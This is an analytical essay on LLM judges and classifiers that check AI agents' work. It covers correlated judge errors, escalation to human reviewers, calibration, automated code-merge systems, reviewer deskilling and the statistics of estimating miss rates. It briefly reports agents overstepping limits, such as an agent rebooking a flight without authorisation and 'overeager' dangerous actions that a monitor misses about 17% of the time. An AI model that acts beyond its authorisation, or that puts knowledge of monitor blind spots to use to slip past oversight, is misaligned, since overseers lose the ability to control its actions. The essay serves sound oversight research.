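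Mixing strong and weak models worked better. The correlation between frontier and small open-weight judges was only 0.07. By the formula above, a frontier judge that is wrong 11% of the time and a second one from another provider would be wrong together on about 5.3% of pairs. If the second judge is instead a small model that is wrong 34% of the time, the figure is about 4.8%. The much weaker model is at least as good as a second judge because it fails on different items. It would also raise many more false alarms if its rejection alone could block an item, so pairing it with a frontier judge makes more sense where a false alarm does little harm.

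Larger panels run into the same limit. A common estimate of how many independent votes *n* judges are worth is

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

where ρ is the average correlation between their errors. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied it to nine models from seven families that judged whether one sentence followed from another. With an average correlation of 0.39, the nine were worth 2.2 independent votes, and no number of similar judges could be worth more than about 2.6. The majority was right 72.0% of the time, while the best single judge reached 71.8%. On two other datasets, the best single judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points.

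Even when all nine models gave the same verdict, it was wrong 9% of the time. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items. If their errors had been independent, that would be expected on fewer than one. Kohli chose to include many sentences on which people disagree, and took the majority view of 100 human annotators as correct. Some of these "errors" may therefore be a shared reading of an ambiguous sentence. The panel also had a low number of effective votes on RewardBench, where its accuracy was much higher.

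Panels can still help an organisation that doesn't know which judge is best, since earlier work found that a panel can beat its average member. The voting rule also matters. If any one of Kohli's nine judges could have blocked an item, only the 51 unanimous failures would have got through. But at least one judge was wrong on 71% of items, so this rule would probably have blocked many sound items too. It suits rare, irreversible actions much better than routine pull requests, and is close to the rule Monperrus proposes.

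Majority voting can reduce accuracy. On 300 comparisons of response safety, the three frontier judges that Hossain and colleagues tested were right 71% of the time on average, but their majority was right only 68%. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports a similar result for models answering questions rather than judging. A vote among 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best model alone. At least one model correctly answered 98.4% of the questions, but when models were wrong they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average, so the wrong option often outvoted the right one.

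Deterministic checks, such as tests, type checkers and fixed rules, fail for different reasons than models do. A rule against pushing to a shared branch applies however a model interprets the user's request, and a test that runs the code isn't affected by how persuasive the code looks. Such checks can catch faults that every model misses, but they cover only what somebody thought to specify. METR's maintainers rejected many changes that had passed these checks. The checks can also be too strict. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* explains that developers often write a test to confirm one specific change, so the test may reject a different solution that works just as well.

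Tests lose much of their independence if the agent writes them. If a customer wants a $10 discount applied after tax but the agent thinks it should come before, the agent will write code that applies the discount too early and a test that expects the wrong total, and the test will pass. A judge that reads both may be convinced because they agree. The check is more independent if someone else works out the expected totals from the customer's instructions, or if the judge has to look up the rule instead of inferring it from the code.

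An organisation can measure the overlap directly by collecting mistakes that its own agent has made and people have confirmed, running each proposed check on them, and counting the mistakes that all the checks miss. If one judge misses 20 of 100 such mistakes and a second judge misses 18 of the same 20, adding the second catches only two more. A check that misses only five of the 20 is a better addition, even if it is slower or less accurate overall.

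## Sending uncertain cases to people

A judge does not have to decide every case. It can settle the clear ones and escalate the rest, which means passing them to a person. Auto mode's return to manual approval after repeated blocks is a crude version of this. If people can review *R* items a day and the judge escalates a share *h* of everything it reads, the gate can handle at most

R / h

items a day. A team that manages 80 reviews a day can therefore support 800 items at an escalation rate of 10%. In the earlier example, fifteen reviewers could read 120 of the 217 pull requests that arrived each day. They would keep up if the judge settled 45% of them, although waits would be long with so little slack.

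Both numbers can change. Escalated items tend to be the difficult ones, and if they take twice as long to review, *R* falls from 80 to 40 and the ceiling from 800 to 400. The escalation rate can also jump when agents start on an unfamiliar kind of work, and a rise from 10% to 20% would halve the ceiling again, to 200.

### Choosing what to escalate

The simplest method is to ask the judge how confident it is and send the case to a person when its confidence is low. This worked badly when Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, tested it with GPT-4-turbo, which had to predict which of two chatbot answers people preferred. When one of the model's correct verdicts was compared with one of its wrong ones, its stated confidence was higher for the correct verdict only 55% of the time, against 50% by chance. Current models may do better, but an organisation would need to check.

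Disagreement is usually a better signal. An organisation can ask several judges, or ask one judge twice with the material in a different order, and escalate the item when the verdicts differ. This catches items that judges find hard but misses errors they share, so it would have escalated none of the items on which Kohli's nine judges were unanimously wrong.

Fixed rules send cases to a person based on what could go wrong, regardless of the judge's confidence. At Vercel, a web-hosting company, a person must review any pull request that changes 100 or more files or touches files with designated owners, whatever the model concludes (Phamous, Taylor and Dodds, 2026, *58% of PRs in our largest monorepo merge without human review*). For agents that act on live systems, the natural rule is to ask before doing anything irreversible. *HAS-BENCH* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent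 that had to rebook a passenger on the cheapest economy flights. Working alone, it changed the booking without authorisation and kept business class. When it had to ask questions and get approval first, it booked the right cabin. Putting the human in charge of the whole task produced the same booking but took 50% more turns.

*Risk Is Not Review Value* (2026) argues that an item's priority for human review should depend on the stakes, how likely the output is to be wrong, whether a person could do anything about it, and what the review costs. In the paper's benchmark, ranking by all of these factors did about as well as ranking by risk alone on one measure and better on another, under its own assumptions about which errors people could act on.

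Of these methods, only random sampling will reliably find examples of the judge's high-confidence mistakes, because it also selects high-confidence items that no rule covers. It catches very few faults directly. If 30 of 9,500 accepted items are faulty, a random sample of 500 will contain one or two of them. It is mainly useful for estimating how many faulty items the judge accepts. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) shows how to combine such a sample with the judge's ratings to get the same precision from fewer human reviews.

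### Calibrating the threshold

Any confidence score needs a cut-off. Jung and colleagues developed a way to choose one that comes with a statistical guarantee.

They first replaced the judge's stated confidence with a better score. The model receives a few examples of one annotator's past choices and then judges the new item. It repeats this with examples from other annotators, typically using five annotators in all. The score is the average probability that these simulated annotators assign to the favoured answer, so it is low when they disagree. On the chatbot answers, this raised the 55% figure to 72%.

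The researchers set the threshold using about 500 items that people had already labelled. They began with a very strict threshold, counted how often the judge disagreed with people on the items it would accept, and calculated an upper confidence bound on the true disagreement rate. They then relaxed the threshold step by step and stopped before the bound rose above the chosen limit. Suppose the limit is 10% and the judge accepts 250 of the 500 items at some threshold. The threshold passes if the judge disagrees with people on 18 of them (7.2%), because the 90% upper bound is just under 10%, but it fails if the judge disagrees on 19.

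The procedure guarantees that

P(judge agrees with people | judge accepts the case) ≥ 1 − α

where α is the limit on disagreement. The guarantee can fail if the labelled sample happens to be unrepresentative, but the probability of that is at most δ, which the researchers set to 10%.

In tests on summaries with a target of 90% agreement, the method met the target in 90.8% of 1,000 trials, as designed, but it judged only 55.7% of the items. "Escalate" in the paper's title means passing an item to a stronger model, and no model gave a verdict on the other 44.3%. If people had to review those, 80 reviews a day would be enough for a total of about 180 items rather than 800.

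The cases the method declines to judge are also harder for people. On chatbot conversations, an average of 90% of annotators agreed with the majority on items the method judged, compared with 82% on items it declined. People may therefore be less reliable than usual on escalated cases.

### What the guarantee leaves out

The guarantee concerns agreement with whoever supplied the labels, so a judge can meet it while missing the same faults as those people.

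It is also an average over everything the judge accepts, so a judge that passes everything could satisfy it when faults are rare. A safety gate needs a limit on the miss rate instead, and calibrating that limit takes many labelled faults.

Finally, the labelled items have to resemble the ones the judge will meet in use. Jung and colleagues tested this by calibrating on answers from one set of chatbots and judging answers from another, and the method still met its target more than 90% of the time. The change was mild, though, because both sets of answers came from the same collection of conversations. Replacing the judge also invalidates the threshold, because the new model's scores may mean something different. Benjamin Stark writes that the software company Ona treats swapping the model in its automatic approval system as a material change to the approval policy.

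Newer methods improve the confidence score or the type of label, but still rely on the assumption about similar data. *SCOPE* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) has the judge compare two answers in both orders and averages the probabilities, so a judge that only favours one position comes out as uncertain. With the error limit set at 10%, 9.7% to 9.9% of accepted verdicts were wrong, and the method accepted up to 2.4 times as many verdicts as simpler baselines. But swapping the order does not correct a preference for longer answers, because the same answer is longer in both orders.

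In *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026), the same three researchers calibrate the judge on whether an answer is factually correct instead of whether people prefer it, which is closer to what a gate has to check. When its verdict is uncertain, the judge searches the web and tries again, and it flags the item for human review only if the verdict is still uncertain. Many of the cases that seem to need a person may therefore only need more evidence. The researchers did not implement the human review, so the study did not measure how many of the flagged items people would get right.

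### Faults that never reach a reviewer

Suppose a judge reads 10,000 items, of which 100 are faulty. It escalates 500 items to people, including 70 of the faulty ones, and accepts the rest. If people catch 80% of the faulty items they receive, they find 56 and miss 14. The judge also accepted 30, so 44 faulty items go undetected in total. If people catch only 30%, they find 21, and 79 go undetected.

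In general, if there are *F* faults, the judge escalates a share *s* of them and people catch a share *c* of those, the number that escape is

F(1 − sc)

| Share of faults the judge escalates | Escapes if people catch 30% | Escapes if people catch 80% | Escapes if people catch all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 79 | 44 | 30 |
| 90% | 73 | 28 | 10 |

Even perfect reviewers can't catch the 30 faults that the judge confidently accepted. *Jev-LiteMAS* (2026) describes the same limit in a system where a cheap model screens work for a more expensive one. A better judge also helps little if the reviewers are inattentive. Raising the share of faults escalated from 70% to 90% lets reviewers catch 16 more if they find 80% of those sent to them, but only six more if they find 30%.

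Full human review would do better than this if the reviewers stayed careful. If they caught 80% of faults across all 10,000 items, only 20 would escape. But at 80 reviews a day, it would take 125 days instead of just over six. If pressure to go faster cut the catch rate to 30%, 70 faults would escape, compared with 44 when the same people review 500 items carefully. This seems to me the strongest argument for escalation, but it depends on people using the extra time to review more carefully.

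Reviewers might catch more faults among the escalated items, because people searching images miss a smaller share of targets when targets are more common. In the example, 14% of the escalated items are faulty, compared with 1% of all items.

### Merging low-risk changes automatically

Several software companies already route changes by risk, and some have published outcomes. Meta's system, RADAR, is by far the largest of them. Adams, Banga and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta*, explain that a change has to pass three layers to merge without a person:

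1. Fixed rules exclude open-source code, code that falls under financial reporting law and anything that requires an additional review. Each set of instructions that Meta's coding agent follows must also have caused no production incidents in the past 60 days.
2. A machine-learning model scores how likely the change is to cause an incident. Depending on the source, only the safest 20% or 50% of agent-written changes qualify, and by default only the safest 5% of human-written ones.
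3. An LLM judge reads the code. It must be at least 8 out of 10 confident and must place every part of the change in a safe category, such as formatting or the removal of unused code.

Some purely mechanical changes skip the last two layers because engineers have approved the script that generates them. Agent-written changes that pass still wait a set period before merging, and a person can reject them during that time.

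RADAR has reviewed 535,290 changes and merged 331,720. Developers reverted the changes it reviewed at a third of the rate of other changes, and those changes caused production incidents at a fiftieth of the rate. These ratios are weak evidence about the judge, because the system selects changes that were likely to be safe anyway. Adams and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is not causal, and their example of a risk-score setting suggests how much selection could explain. The setting flags 10% of changes and catches 60% of those that cause incidents, so the unflagged changes would cause incidents at about 7% of the rate of the flagged ones, even without an LLM judge.

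In the same example, escalating changes to people based on the risk score alone would miss 40% of those that cause incidents.

Meta also relaxed the risk threshold from the safest 25% of changes to the safest 50%, and Adams and colleagues conclude that safety did not suffer. But they report incident and revert rates only for all the changes combined, so their figures can't show whether either rate rose after the threshold was relaxed.

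Vercel's data allow a closer comparison, because they cover low-risk changes both with and without review. A model labels each pull request high or low risk for about five cents, and low-risk ones can merge without a person. Developers reverted none of the 671 low-risk changes that skipped review and two of the 513 that people reviewed anyway. That difference could easily be due to chance, and authors could choose whether to ask for a review, so the reviewed changes may have been the ones they were less sure about. Reviewers also left no comment on 70% of the changes they looked at voluntarily. The result suggests that skipping a mostly nominal review of simple changes does little harm, but it can't show what careful review would have caught.

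The classifier treats a change as low risk if it finds no evidence of risk in the code. It could therefore miss risks caused by omissions, such as a new page that lacks a permission check. Phamous and colleagues report that it labels 92% of security changes high risk, so the other 8% could merge without review.

Only one change in the trial caused an incident that led Vercel to roll back a deployment. The classifier had labelled it high risk, and a person reviewed and approved it. One case proves little, but a better classifier can't prevent failures in which a reviewer approves a risky change that was already flagged.

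Some reviewers at Vercel appear to have reviewed more carefully once their workload fell from 13 pull requests a week to just over five. The share of high-risk changes whose reviews included security concerns rose from 6.3% to 27.2%, although the classifier's warnings may have prompted some of these concerns. The share of high-risk changes that people approved with little scrutiny fell only from 12.4% to 11.9%.

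Reports on speed are also mixed. High-risk, large changes at Vercel waited 9 hours for a first review, down from 24.7. Wang (2026) reports in *Code review bottlenecks* that his company, Assembled, merged 3.5 times as many large pull requests after it began approving low-risk ones automatically, even though its automated reviewer generally did not approve large ones. This would be expected if routine work had been crowding out difficult reviews. But *How we taught AI to approve pull requests (not just review them)* reports that escalated changes at Customer.io took about a day to approve, compared with a median of 3.5 hours for all changes before the system existed. Part of that gap must come from comparing difficult changes with all changes.

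Intercom's *AI is approving our pull requests* reports no reverts among just over 100 automatically approved changes in a pilot, but that sample is too small to rule out a revert rate of 3%. It also reports that developers reverted AI-written backend code about a tenth as often as human-written code. That comparison is by author rather than by reviewer, and agents may have received the easier tasks.

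### Reviewers who see only the exceptions

In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that the more a system does by itself, the less prepared its operator is to take over, which she called an "irony of automation". Mitchell and colleagues apply the argument to people who oversee AI agents. Escalation may be especially prone to this problem because it removes the routine cases from which reviewers learn what normal work looks like. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) warns that people who handle only complex exceptions will lack the awareness to handle them well. For example, a reviewer who hasn't seen the last 200 small changes to a payment system may not notice that the next one conflicts with them.

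The most direct evidence comes from colonoscopy, where software highlights possible growths on the screen. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Budzyń and colleagues of 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. In the three months before the software arrived, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a potentially precancerous growth, in 28.4% of procedures. In the three months after, they found one in 22.4% of the procedures they performed without it. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) lists objections to reading this as a loss of skill: the patients differed between the two periods, the study did not report how long doctors spent looking, and detection of advanced growths did not fall significantly.

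A later trial in Norway found no such loss. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 procedures before, during and after use of the software. Experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of procedures beforehand and 27.2% afterwards, not a significant change.

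The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. In the Polish study, the adjusted odds of finding a growth fell by an estimated 31% (confidence interval 11% to 47%). For experienced doctors in Norway, the estimated fall was 7%, with an interval from a 24% fall to a 12% rise. Both results are compatible with a moderate loss. Neither study tests escalation, because these doctors still examined every patient themselves, while a reviewer who sees 5% of the items loses far more practice.

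Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, use a mathematical model to show why organisations might let human skill decline even if they foresee the loss. When the automated checker works well, an extra hour of human practice prevents few additional errors, so an organisation that minimises its expected costs pays for less practice. In their example, the organisation with the best checker detects 99.3% of errors while the checker works, but only 21.5% when the checker first fails. An organisation with a less informative checker detects 75.0% at that point, because its staff have stayed in practice. These figures come from the model's assumptions rather than from measurements, but the mechanism is plausible.

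Aviation and nuclear power deal with this by requiring practice. As Gan and Gan describe, an American airline pilot must have made three take-offs and landings in the aircraft type within the past 90 days. A reactor operator who works too few shifts in a quarter must complete 40 hours under supervision before resuming. Research on pilots suggests that the mental skills of manual flying fade faster than the physical ones, which is a bad sign for code review because it is almost entirely mental work.

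An organisation could do something similar by giving its reviewers a random share *g* of the items that the judge accepted, mixed in with the escalated ones and without the judge's verdict. The reviewers would keep seeing routine work, and the organisation would get its estimate of confident mistakes from the same items. The ceiling becomes

R / (h + (1 − h)g)

If the team can do 80 reviews a day and 10% of items are escalated, it can support about 800 items a day. Reviewing a 2% sample of the rest as well lowers that to about 680. It is unknown whether 2% is enough to preserve a reviewer's skill.

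## How much evidence a judge needs, and what it costs

An organisation measures a judge's error rates by comparing its verdicts with those of experts. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge For Evaluation*, a consultant's guide based on work with more than 30 companies, describes a common way to start. The organisation picks one expert, such as a lawyer for a tool that analyses legal documents, who marks each output pass or fail and explains why. Developers add some of these explanations to the judge's instructions as examples, then revise the instructions until the judge agrees with the expert well enough. The guide suggests starting with about 30 outputs and adding more until no new kinds of failure appear.

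Thirty outputs may be enough to learn what the expert wants, but they are too few to estimate the miss rate precisely. If five of the 30 are faulty and the judge catches all five, its true miss rate could still be as high as 45% (the upper limit at 95% confidence). Developers also need separate cases for the final test, because they have already adjusted the judge to fit the first set.

The experts should label items without seeing the judge's verdict, which could sway them. They also have to label some items the judge passed, since any faults it missed are among those.

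Expert time is expensive, particularly in fields such as clinical text, as Unell, Dullerud and colleagues point out in *Smarter Sampling for LLM Judges*. A model can do some of the labelling to save that time. In the tests reported in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), human experts had scored only 15 of the 54 code-quality cases, and a model calibrated against those experts labelled the other 39. The paper acknowledges this as a real weakness. Most of its agreement figures measure agreement between two models, which could miss the same problems.

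### Why the raw pass rate misleads

The easiest result to report from a judge is its pass rate, the share of items it accepts. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows how far this can be from the share that are correct. In its example, a judge accepts 30% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of correct ones. It passes 60% of a system's answers if half are correct, and 84% if 90% are correct. The pass rate overstates the weaker system's accuracy and understates the stronger one's, so a real improvement of 40 percentage points looks like 24.

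A judge that agrees closely with experts can still misestimate the pass rate. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, prove that a judge that gives the correct verdict 95% of the time can overstate or understate the rate by up to five percentage points, which is a large error if only 1% of items are faulty.

If the organisation knows the judge's error rates, it can correct the figure. Let *p* be the true share of faulty items, *m* the miss rate and *a* the false alarm rate. The judge flags the faults it catches, plus the sound items it wrongly suspects, so its flag rate *f* is

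f = p(1 − m) + (1 − p)a

Solving for *p* gives

p = (f − a) / (1 − m − a)

The true fault rate is the flag rate minus the false alarm rate, divided by one minus the sum of the false alarm rate and the miss rate. This is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, named after a 1978 paper on screening tests for disease. It works only if the judge makes errors at the same rates on live items as it did on the labelled ones.

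Auto mode's classifier had a miss rate of 17% on real overeager actions and a false alarm rate of 0.4%. Suppose it flags 1% of the actions it reads:

p = (0.01 − 0.004) / (1 − 0.17 − 0.004) = 0.0073

About 73 in every 10,000 actions are then dangerous. The classifier flags 100 actions, of which about 60 are dangerous and 40 are safe, and it misses about 12 dangerous ones. Someone who saw only the 1% flag rate would overestimate how often the agent takes dangerous actions and would not know that the classifier had missed any.

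The correction is unreliable when the flag rate is close to the false alarm rate. At a flag rate of 0.4%, the formula gives a fault rate of zero, and below that a negative one. The judge may still be catching some faults, but too few to distinguish from its false alarms.

### How uncertain the answer is

The estimate of 12 missed actions per 10,000 is very uncertain, because the 17% miss rate comes from only 52 cases. Anthropic doesn't publish the number of misses, but 17% of 52 is about nine, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 9% to 30% for the miss rate. Putting those limits into the formula gives between about 6 and 25 missed actions per 10,000. The published rates may also be averages over several runs, since no whole number of cases out of 52 gives the fast filter's 6.6%.

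The 52 cases may also be easier than typical ones. Anthropic took them from sessions where an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards. The sample therefore excludes dangerous actions that nobody noticed, which the classifier may be worse at spotting.

Lee and colleagues give a confidence interval for the corrected fault rate that allows for every source of sampling error. Leaving out some small adjustments, its standard error is

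√[ f(1 − f)/n + p²m(1 − m)/n_d + (1 − p)²a(1 − a)/n_s ] / (1 − m − a)

Here *n* is the number of items the judge has read, and n_d and n_s are the numbers of faulty and sound items that experts have labelled. If auto mode's classifier had read 10,000 actions, the standard error of the estimated fault rate would be about 0.15 percentage points, and the fault rate would lie between about 0.4% and 1.0%. Uncertainty about the miss rate contributes less than a tenth of the variance in that estimate, but it accounts for most of the uncertainty about how many faults get through, which matters more for a gate. An organisation can therefore have a fairly good estimate of how often its agent errs and still know very little about how many faults its judge misses.

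*Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) uses the same reasoning to test whether a system's failure rate is below a safety limit. It converts the limit into a flag rate, then lowers that rate to allow for uncertainty. For example, a judge with auto mode's error rates would flag 1.23% of actions from an agent with a fault rate of exactly 1%. To claim with 95% confidence that the fault rate is under 1%, the organisation would need the judge to read 10,000 actions and flag less than about 1.0% of them. Most of the gap between 1.23% and 1.0% is due to the limited number of actions and labels, so more data would narrow it.

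### Combining a few labels with many verdicts

Another approach starts from the judge's average verdict and uses expert labels to estimate how far off it is. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, developed the general method. It gives valid confidence intervals without any assumptions about the model that makes the predictions. For a fault rate, the estimate is

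(judge's flag rate on all items) + (experts' fault rate − judge's flag rate, both on the labelled items)

Suppose a judge flags 1% of 100,000 actions, and experts label a random sample of 2,000. In that sample, the experts find faults in 0.85% of actions and the judge flags 1.2%. The estimated fault rate for all 100,000 actions is 1% + (0.85% − 1.2%), or 0.65%. This is lower than the 0.85% estimate from the expert labels alone because the sample, by chance, contained a larger share of actions that the judge flagged than the full set did.

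Adding a poor judge's verdicts to the expert labels can make the estimate worse than using the labels alone. *PPI++* (Angelopoulos, 2023) fixes this by giving the verdicts less weight when they predict the labels poorly. With very many verdicts and the best weight, the share of labels still needed is 1 − *r*², where *r* is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the experts'.

The table applies these methods to a judge with auto mode's error rates and to two hypothetical judges. It shows how many randomly chosen labels each method needs for every 100 that experts would need without a judge:

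| Judge | Share of items that are faulty | Correction formula | Plain prediction-powered inference | Weighted version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misses 17%, false alarms 0.4% | 0.73% | 101 | 72 | 50 |
| Misses 50%, false alarms 1% | 1% | 517 | 150 | 84 |
| Misses 10%, false alarms 5% | 1% | 670 | 486 | 87 |

A judge with auto mode's rates would be right about 99.5% of the time but would still cut the number of labels needed by only half. The judge with the lowest miss rate saves the fewest labels, because its false alarms far outnumber the real faults. A judge that is good at blocking faults can therefore still be poor at measuring how common they are.

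Published results are similarly modest. Dorner and colleagues prove that if a judge is no more accurate than the model it assesses, no method of this kind can reduce the number of expert labels needed by more than half. They found larger savings only when leading models judged much weaker ones. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) proves that prediction-powered estimates vary less than those from the correction formula. Lee and colleagues tested seven judges on Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two answers, and found that expert-style labels alone would have given a more precise estimate than correcting any judge's results. On an easier benchmark, even the small model GPT-4.1-mini was good enough to help.

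*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) gets more accurate estimates from small samples by estimating the fault rate and the judge's error rates together, and restricting the error rates to a plausible range. A version that treats high-confidence and low-confidence verdicts separately reduced the mean squared error by up to about 30% compared with the best alternative. The method introduces some bias if the true error rates fall outside the range, so it is better suited to tracking quality than to proving that a gate is safe.

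A major advantage of the correction formula is that its labelled cases don't need to contain faults in the same proportion as live work, so an organisation can deliberately collect faulty ones. Prediction-powered inference needs labels from a random sample, which may contain hardly any faults.

### Reporting a judge's results

Correcting for a judge's errors can also make a result less accurate. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) compared two models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on biology questions with known answers. Gemma was 4.8 percentage points more accurate, but the raw verdicts from the judge, Mistral Large, put it 12.7 points behind. Applying the same correction to both models put Gemma 33 points behind, with a confidence interval from 19 to 49, so the result was further from the truth and still looked conclusive.

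The reason is that the judge was much worse at assessing Gemma's answers than Qwen's. Fiedler summarises a judge's quality with Youden's J, which is the denominator of the correction formula:

J = 1 − m − a

J, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses, was 0.38 for Qwen's answers but only 0.09 for Gemma's. Dividing by a small number magnifies any error in the numerator, including error from assuming that the judge treats both models alike. Prediction-powered inference, with separate labels for each model, correctly put Gemma ahead, but by 14.9 points instead of 4.8.

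When an organisation tests a new agent with its existing judge, the judge may rate the new agent more highly because that agent's mistakes are harder to detect. Comparing the new and old agents' flag rates, corrected or not, cannot rule this out unless experts have labelled work from both.

Fiedler recommends that a report state whether its figures are raw or corrected, how many expert labels they are based on, and whether those labels came from the system under test. It should also give the judge's two error rates and J, all with confidence intervals, and explain which sources of randomness the intervals include. A comparison should also show how much J differs between the systems. If J is low or differs a lot, Fiedler recommends making a weaker claim instead of looking for an estimator that gives a better answer.

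For a gate, it would help to report the number of faulty cases along with the miss rate. "Missed nine of 52" describes the same result as "misses 17%", but it also lets the reader see how little evidence there is.

### The price of rare faults

Suppose an organisation wants to show that its judge misses fewer than 1% of faults. If the true miss rate were 1%, the probability that the judge would catch all of *n* independent faults is 0.99ⁿ. The organisation needs that probability to be at most 5%, so that a clean result would be unlikely unless the judge really were better than 1%:

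n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(0.99) ≈ 298.1

It therefore needs 299 faulty cases with no misses. The number rises to 473 if the judge misses one and to 628 if it misses two.

Faulty cases may be very rare in live work. If one item in 1,000 is faulty, experts would have to label about 299,000 randomly chosen items to find the 299 faulty ones needed. At five minutes each, that would take about 25,000 hours, or a year's work for about 15 people. Many organisations would spend less if they simply reviewed the work.

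| Miss rate to rule out | Faulty cases needed, with no misses | Items to label if 1 in 1,000 is faulty | Hours at five minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 29,000 | 2,400 |
| 5% | 59 | 59,000 | 4,900 |
| 1% | 299 | 299,000 | 24,900 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 2,995,000 | 249,600 |

A good judge may also fail this test. One with a true miss rate of 0.5%, half the limit, has only a 22% chance of catching all 299 faults. An organisation that wants a 90% chance of passing needs a judge that misses fewer than about one fault in 2,800, or a larger test that tolerates a few misses.

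Experts can find faults faster by concentrating on items that another check has marked as risky. This works well if they also label a random sample of the unmarked items and give each of those more weight in the estimate. Without that sample, the test excludes every fault the other check missed, and the judge will often miss those faults too.

### What seeded faults leave out

The fastest way to obtain 299 faulty cases is to make them. If writing and confirming a realistic fault takes an hour, the set takes about 300 hours instead of 25,000. The organisation also needs sound items to measure the false alarm rate, but those are plentiful.

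The saving depends on whether the seeded faults are as hard to detect as real ones. Auto mode's classifier missed 5.7% of the 1,000 synthetic data leaks (confidence interval about 4% to 7%) and 17% of the real overeager actions. These are different kinds of danger, so the gap does not show that synthetic cases are easier in general. But using 5.7% in the worked example would give about four missed actions per 10,000 instead of 12. A large synthetic test can therefore give a precise miss rate that does not apply to real actions.

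Seeded faults cover only the types of fault that somebody thought of. If 90% of an agent's real faults belong to types in the test set, and the judge misses 1% of those but all of the remaining 10%, its true miss rate is 10.9%. Adding more seeded faults of the same types would never reveal this. Omissions and misunderstandings of what a user wanted are probably the hardest faults to seed, because they depend on something outside the item being judged. For example, auto mode's mistakes about consent are hard to reproduce without a real user.

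Using a model to write the faults makes the test set cheaper, but a judge built on a similar model may catch the faults that model can generate and miss those that neither would generate. Past incidents are a better source, although they include only faults that somebody eventually noticed. A reasonable test set would combine past incidents, confirmed mistakes by the organisation's own agent and seeded faults, with the judge's miss rate reported separately for each group.

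### Where testing stops being enough

Aviation engineers faced a more extreme version of this problem. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, examined systems that must fail no more than about once in a billion hours. By the same arithmetic, demonstrating that rate with 95% confidence takes three billion hours of testing without a failure. A thousand copies running in parallel would need about 340 years.

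Multiplying the error rates of several checks seems to reduce the evidence needed. If an agent makes a dangerous mistake in one action in 1,000 and the judge misses one in 1,000 of those mistakes, one action in a million is dangerous and gets through. The organisation could support the judge's miss rate with about 3,000 faulty cases. A second judge with the same miss rate would seem to lower the combined rate to one in a billion.

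That last step requires the two judges to fail independently. Butler and Finelli examined the same argument for independently written versions of a program and concluded that no feasible experiment could justify assuming independence at such low failure rates. Their objection is stronger for LLM judges, whose errors are known to be correlated.

*Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) uses a Bayesian argument to reach a similar conclusion, that a long clean record justifies much less confidence than most people would expect. If someone starts with no strong opinion about a system and then sees it run for some period without failing, there is only about an even chance that it will run for another period of the same length without failing. Under the same assumption, a judge that has caught 300 faults in a row has about a 50% chance of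 catching all of the next 300.

Most organisations do not need a judge that fails only once in a billion cases. These limits matter where a single missed fault could kill someone, because test results alone can't show that the judge is reliable enough. The organisation then needs other evidence too, or has to reduce the harm a missed fault can do.

### Audits and revalidation

A miss rate describes one judge checking one agent's work on one kind of input. When any of these changes, some of the evidence goes out of date:

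| What changes | What the organisation has to redo |
|---|---|
| The judge's model or instructions | Run the new judge on the existing labelled cases |
| The agent's model or tools | Collect and label the new agent's mistakes, then test the judge on them |
| The kind of work or users | Label a fresh sample of items and add faults typical of the new work |
| The policy on what is acceptable | Have experts relabel the affected cases, then retest the judge |

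Changing the judge is the cheapest case because the old expert labels still apply and, as Fiedler notes, neither correction method needs new human labels. At Cloudflare's average cost of $1.19 per review, running a judge on 299 seeded faults would cost about $356, so an organisation could repeat the test every week to catch unannounced changes to a supplier's model. But if developers keep adjusting the judge until it passes, the test set gradually becomes training material, so they need to keep some cases back and replace them from time to time.

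Changing the agent is more expensive, and organisations are more likely to overlook it because the judge itself hasn't changed. A better agent may make fewer mistakes, but the remaining ones may be the hardest to detect, so the judge's miss rate could rise. An organisation that upgrades its agent every few months has to pay for new labels just as often.

Regular audits can reveal unannounced changes, but only large ones. In the worked example, about 12 of every 9,900 accepted actions are dangerous. A monthly audit of 2,000 accepted actions, at five minutes each, would take about 167 hours and find two or three dangerous ones. If the number of missed faults doubled, the audit would find about five. But even with no change, it would find five or more in about one month in nine, so a single month's result would be weak evidence. Seeded faults reveal a decline in the judge sooner and with less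 review time, but only the audit can reveal a new kind of mistake by the agent.

*llm judges arent the shortcut you think* (2025), a post by a search consultant, also argues from experience with clients that judges need their own data and monitoring before they are useful. The teams most attracted to a judge are often short of both.

### When a judge pays for itself

An organisation can compare these costs with the reviewers' time it would save. Let *N* be the number of items a year at which the judge breaks even:

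N = kV / [ (1 − h)(1 − g)tw − j − p(m_J − m_R)L ]

The symbols have these meanings:

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| k, V | Number of validations a year, and the cost of each |
| h | Share of items the judge escalates to a person |
| g | Share of accepted items that people audit |
| t, w | Hours to review an item, and the cost of an hour |
| j | Cost of running the judge on an item |
| p | Share of items that are faulty |
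| m_J | Share of faults that get through with the judge, including those that people miss after escalation |
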